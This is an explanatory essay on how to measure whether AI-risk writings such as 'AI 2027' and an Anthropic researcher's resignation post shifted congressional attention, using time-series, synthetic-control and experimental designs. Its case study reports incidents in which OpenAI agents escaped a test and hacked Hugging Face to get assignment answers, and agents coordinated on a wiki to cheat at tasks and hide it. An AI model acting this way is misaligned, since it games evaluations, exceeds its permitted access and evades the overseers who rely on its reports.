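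In the invented legislature, mentions rose from 40 to 60 but would have reached 55 anyway. Suppose the 55 came from projecting a trend in which mentions grew by 5 a month, from 10 in September to 40 in March. If September is month 1, β₀ and β₁ are both 5, and the trend predicts 45 mentions in April, 50 in May and 55 in June. The scenario came out at the start of April, and the actual figures were 48, 54 and 60. These exceed the trend by 3, 4 and 5, so β₂ is 3 and β₃ is 1.

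This result depends heavily on the assumption that the trend would have stayed linear. If interest was accelerating, monthly increases of 5 might have become 6, 7 and 8. Mentions would then have reached 61 in June without the scenario, and the same 60 mentions would imply an effect of −1. Seven months of data from a real legislature would be too irregular to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Busy months also tend to follow busy months, and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the result.

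Even with the right trend, the equation's estimate of the scenario's effect includes every departure from that trend, whatever the cause. OpenAI made o3 generally available on 16 April 2025, 13 days after *AI 2027* came out. Monthly figures can't separate the two events because both happened in April. Daily figures would help only if the scenario had its effect within those 13 days, but most of its audience had not encountered it by then.

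### Building a comparison from unaffected cases

Synthetic control replaces the projected trend with a comparison series built from places the event did not affect. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal devised it to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They combined other Spanish regions, mostly Catalonia and to a lesser extent Madrid, into an artificial region whose economy had resembled the Basque one before the violence.

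Suppose two other legislatures, B and C, never hear about the scenario. In February the legislature under study mentions AGI 35 times, B 25 times and C 65 times. In March the figures are 40, 30 and 70. A mixture of 75% B and 25% C matches the first legislature in both months. For March, for example, 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 is 40. In June B has 44 mentions and C has 88, so the mixture has 55. The legislature under study actually has 60, so the scenario's estimated effect is again 5.

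To check whether a gap of 5 is unusual, the researcher repeats the exercise for every comparison legislature, pretending that the scenario came out there. If several of them also differ from their mixtures by 5 or more, the original gap could easily be due to chance. The check is almost useless with only two comparison legislatures. With 20, the strongest possible result is that the real case has the largest of the 21 gaps, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

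The advantage of this method is that it accounts for worldwide model releases, which raise mentions in B and C as well. But this works only if B and C respond to a release much as the first legislature does. DeepSeek's success, for example, probably alarmed legislators in Washington more than those in Dublin.

### Why scenarios strain both methods

Both methods work less well with a single event, because the effects of other news cannot average out. Combining *AI 2027* with *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040* would give three cases, but these publications had very different audiences and aims.

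The scenario also reached people slowly. Most visitors to its website came after the first few weeks, and 80,000 Hours did not release its film until July. An effect that builds over many months looks much like a change in the underlying trend. A researcher could look for a second jump after the film, but GPT-5 came out four weeks later.

It is also hard to find a legislature that the scenario couldn't reach. *AI 2027* was free online, and people discussed it in London and Brussels as well as Washington. If the scenario accounted for 4 of the comparison legislatures' average of 55 mentions in June, the true counterfactual would be 51 and the scenario's effect 9 mentions, but synthetic control would still give 5.

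Researchers could compare attention across subjects instead of places. Deepfakes and AI copyright would be good comparisons because legislators discuss them more when AI is in the news, but they have little to do with the scenario's plot. Nuclear weapons and climate change would be poor ones because new AI models don't make legislators discuss them more. But a scenario that gets people talking about AI in general might also raise interest in deepfakes, and the comparison would then understate the scenario's effect.

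Publication dates also depend on existing interest, because writers and journalists respond to it. Interest that is rising when a work is published will tend to keep rising, while interest at a peak may fall afterwards even if the work made it higher than it would otherwise have been.

### Does public discussion come before political discussion?

With weekly data, a researcher can check whether one group's discussion of AI regularly comes before another's, rather than relying on a single event. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers who emailed stories to state legislators, did this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts tagged #AI, 1,477 Twitter posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

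Schiff used keywords to identify posts and articles about AI's economic promise, its ethical and social problems, or competition with other countries. He then used autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models to compare what two groups did in the same week. These models account for trends and for the way one week's figures carry over into the next. Without that adjustment, any two growing series would seem related. He also used a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's activity from all three groups' activity in the previous two weeks. If public posts help predict what Congress will post next, even when the model includes Congress's own earlier posts, then changes in public discussion tend to come before changes in what Congress posts.

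In the ARIMA models, a one-standard-deviation rise in public posting was associated with 1.49 more posts a week from Congress, or 22.4% above its baseline of 6.66. A similarly large rise in posts from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public posts. More articles in the *New York Times* were associated with a 13.1% increase in posts from Congress. In the vector autoregression, public discussion accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no comparable influence on public discussion.

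The contrast between 22.4% and 2.4% is weaker evidence of the direction of influence than it appears. In a simple regression, two series are equally correlated whichever one the researcher calls the cause. The percentages can differ because a total of about seven posts a week varies much more, relative to its size, than a total of 31,000. Schiff's models are more complicated, but the two results have almost the same p-values, 0.003 and 0.002, which suggests that the percentages differ for a similar reason. The vector autoregression is better evidence because it uses the order of events.

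However, coming first does not prove causation. A new model could prompt both groups to post, with engineers reacting faster than a senator's staff. Schiff warns that the ARIMA results "cannot safely be interpreted causally", partly because the analysis leaves out news events that could influence both groups. He thought it plausible that policymakers learned about AI mostly from the media and the public, but this is less plausible now that AI companies and campaigners brief so many of them directly.

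Schiff found a statistically significant link between public and congressional posts about AI in general and about its economic promise, but not about ethics or international competition. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half over the three years, while its share of public posts rose only from 5–6% to 8%, so legislators can evidently take up a subject without a comparable rise in public interest. *AI 2027* is largely about competition with China and losing control of AI, so these results give little support to the idea that its large public audience led Congress to take an interest. The results predate ChatGPT, and people who used the #AI tag in 2018 were probably much more specialised than the scenario's audience.

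### Congress and the Coxon post

In September 2026 Congress went from quiet to alarmed within a week, and a single resignation post seemed to be responsible. Crediting the post with the change raises the same problems as crediting a published scenario.

In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published in Transformer on 4 September, Irwin (2026) reported that politicians were busy with other matters. The Senate was in recess until the 14th, and House leaders had cut two weeks from their calendar so members could campaign. Several members had called for hearings on the Hugging Face breach, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for them. A congressional staffer told Irwin that these requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

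On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, posted on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Solender reported that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 100 million views within days.

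The timing is good evidence that the post mattered. The Hugging Face breach had been public since July without causing a comparable reaction, and the calls for action came within three days of the post. Rozen reported for Reuters that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely took a strong part in AI debates. Members also referred to the post. Curi (2026) reports in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Bernie Sanders pointed to it in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing.

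But the post appeared only days after two other alarming pieces of news. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Irwin reported that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers, where the agents were exchanging advice on cheating at tasks and hiding what they did. OpenAI had known for weeks. The story was still in the news on the day Coxon posted, when Euronews covered it in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

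Irwin published her account of a quiet Congress on the same day as the Reuters report, so it could not show how members would react to that report. Coxon posted the following Tuesday, which was the first working day after the weekend because Monday was Labor Day. Some members would probably have spoken out that week even if he had not posted.

Several members who acted that week gave the incidents as their reason. Josh Hawley asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Richard Blumenthal asked it about agents using public websites to coordinate. The following week the two senators wrote that incidents with "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This doesn't rule out that Coxon influenced them, since a senator may prefer citing a documented hack to citing a stranger's prediction.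 Sanders's letter also mentioned the attention AI had been getting "in recent weeks", and one of the experts he invited had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

### Bills that predate the post

A count of bills before and after the post would give Coxon too much credit. On 3 September, five days before he posted, Sanders's office published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, and cited the summer's incidents. The two men set out the bill on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

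A researcher who dates Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence from 23 September will count it as a response to Coxon's post, which came out 15 days earlier. But Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported on 3 September that Sanders had already "introduced" the bill, which would make it evidence against Coxon's influence. Sanders's own views predate even that report. In March, his office published *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which presented a moratorium on data centres as a way to pause AI development.

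Coxon got more credit for a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the story passed from one outlet to another. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote for Semafor that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but described the senators' bill as already in the works. Citing Semafor, LaCasse then reported that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. The News International credited the post with bringing the three senators together on the bill. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), it builds on a bill that he and Klobuchar had advanced out of committee in the previous Congress. Coxon may have sped up the senators' work, which had already begun.

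In the week after the post, members of Congress promoted at least three other bills, all of which predated it. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on testing advanced models the previous autumn, and the FRONTIER Act was public by early August, according to Fortune (2026). An article from Rep. Lieu's office shows that the proposed "kill switch" law followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams reported that two other members introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September, the day of the Sanders and Casar announcement.

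Counting members would be more informative than counting bills. A researcher could list every member who publicly called for action on AI between July and 7 September, including the 20 who signed the letter, and identify those who first did so after the post. The researcher could also count how many of these new speakers mentioned Coxon and how many mentioned only the incidents. The post probably brought new members into the debate, but it seems to have had little to do with the origin of the bills they supported.

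The wider attention did not produce quick agreement. A week after the post, Roll Call found that neither party had settled on a plan, and several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the warnings were overstated. A senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that such extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility.

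Reports that Washington is suddenly paying attention to AI risk also need some caution. Transformer described such a shift in June 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Fifteen months later, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) described another. Perhaps different members of Congress took notice each time, or the earlier attention faded. A rise in attention soon after a publication may not last, and a researcher who stops counting at the peak will exaggerate the publication's effect.

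Coxon's history suggests how a text can have an effect that no before-and-after comparison would find. While at school, he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the danger of AI escaping human control, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). If the book helped shape his fears, it contributed to alarm in Congress twelve years after publication. But he could have learned the same arguments from colleagues at OpenAI or Anthropic.

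### When news and stories work together

News and scenarios may work together rather than compete as explanations. A defender of *AI 2027* could accept that the incidents of 2026 alarmed Congress and still argue that the scenario made those incidents more alarming by giving people a story that they fit.

In the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. A reader might see this as a security failure or an elaborate form of cheating. Someone who has read about AIs that hide their aims from the company that built them may see it as an early stage of that story, and will have an idea of what could come next.

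Prominent people disagreed about what the breach meant. In comments collected by Irwin, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described successive "secret AI civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the breach's investigators, felt it was more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". Irwin reported that their posts got Sanders's attention. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissed the alarm as "another Covid hoax". They were all reacting to the same incident, so their differences must have come at least partly from what they already believed.

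On this account, people could have read *AI 2027* in 2025 without changing their minds, then reacted more strongly to the news in 2026 because they had read it. One FutureSearch forecaster, for example, found the scenario far-fetched until events began to resemble it. An interrupted time series centred on April 2025 would miss this effect, and in one centred on July 2026 it would look like a result of the Hugging Face breach.

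Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. Suppose 30% of people who have seen neither the scenario nor news of an incident worry about losing control of AI. The share is 32% among people who have seen only the scenario, 40% among those who have seen only the news, and 50% among those who have seen both. The scenario adds 2 points without the news and 10 points with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 8 points.

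The argument is plausible, but the examples don't show that *AI 2027* in particular was necessary, because many people had a story about AI taking over long before it was published in April 2025. In 2022, Cotra published her own account of how AI could take over. After the incidents, Representative Sam Liccardo warned of an "intelligence explosion", a central idea in *AI 2027*, but the phrase dates from the 1960s, and he compared the danger with science fiction novels.

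An experiment could measure the interaction directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read *AI 2027* or an unrelated text, then some weeks later randomly assign half of each group to read a factual report of an incident. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 8 points, they would need about 1,225 people in each of the four groups, or 4,900 altogether. That is four times as many as they would need to detect a difference of 8 points between two groups, because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own error.

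Outside an experiment, the most useful data would come from people who had told researchers, before July 2026, their views and whether they had encountered the scenario. If worry rose more among its readers after the Hugging Face breach than among similar people who hadn't read it, that would be some evidence that the scenario and the news interacted. But readers may just follow AI news more closely. To check, researchers could compare the two groups' reactions to AI news that doesn't resemble the plot, such as a report on copyright or job losses. If a gap appeared only after news of rogue agents, general interest in AI would be a much weaker explanation.

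Daily traffic to the scenario's website would also help, because news of the breach could have led people to read *AI 2027*. If visits jumped after the breach, some people were reading it because they were already alarmed, and researchers who asked about it only afterwards would wrongly conclude that it had prepared those people for the news. To test whether another story would have the same effect, researchers could add two groups to the experiment who read a different story about AI taking over, and show the incident report to only one of them. If the report worried them as much as it worried readers of *AI 2027*, the effect would depend on having some story of this kind in mind, possibly even *The Matrix*.
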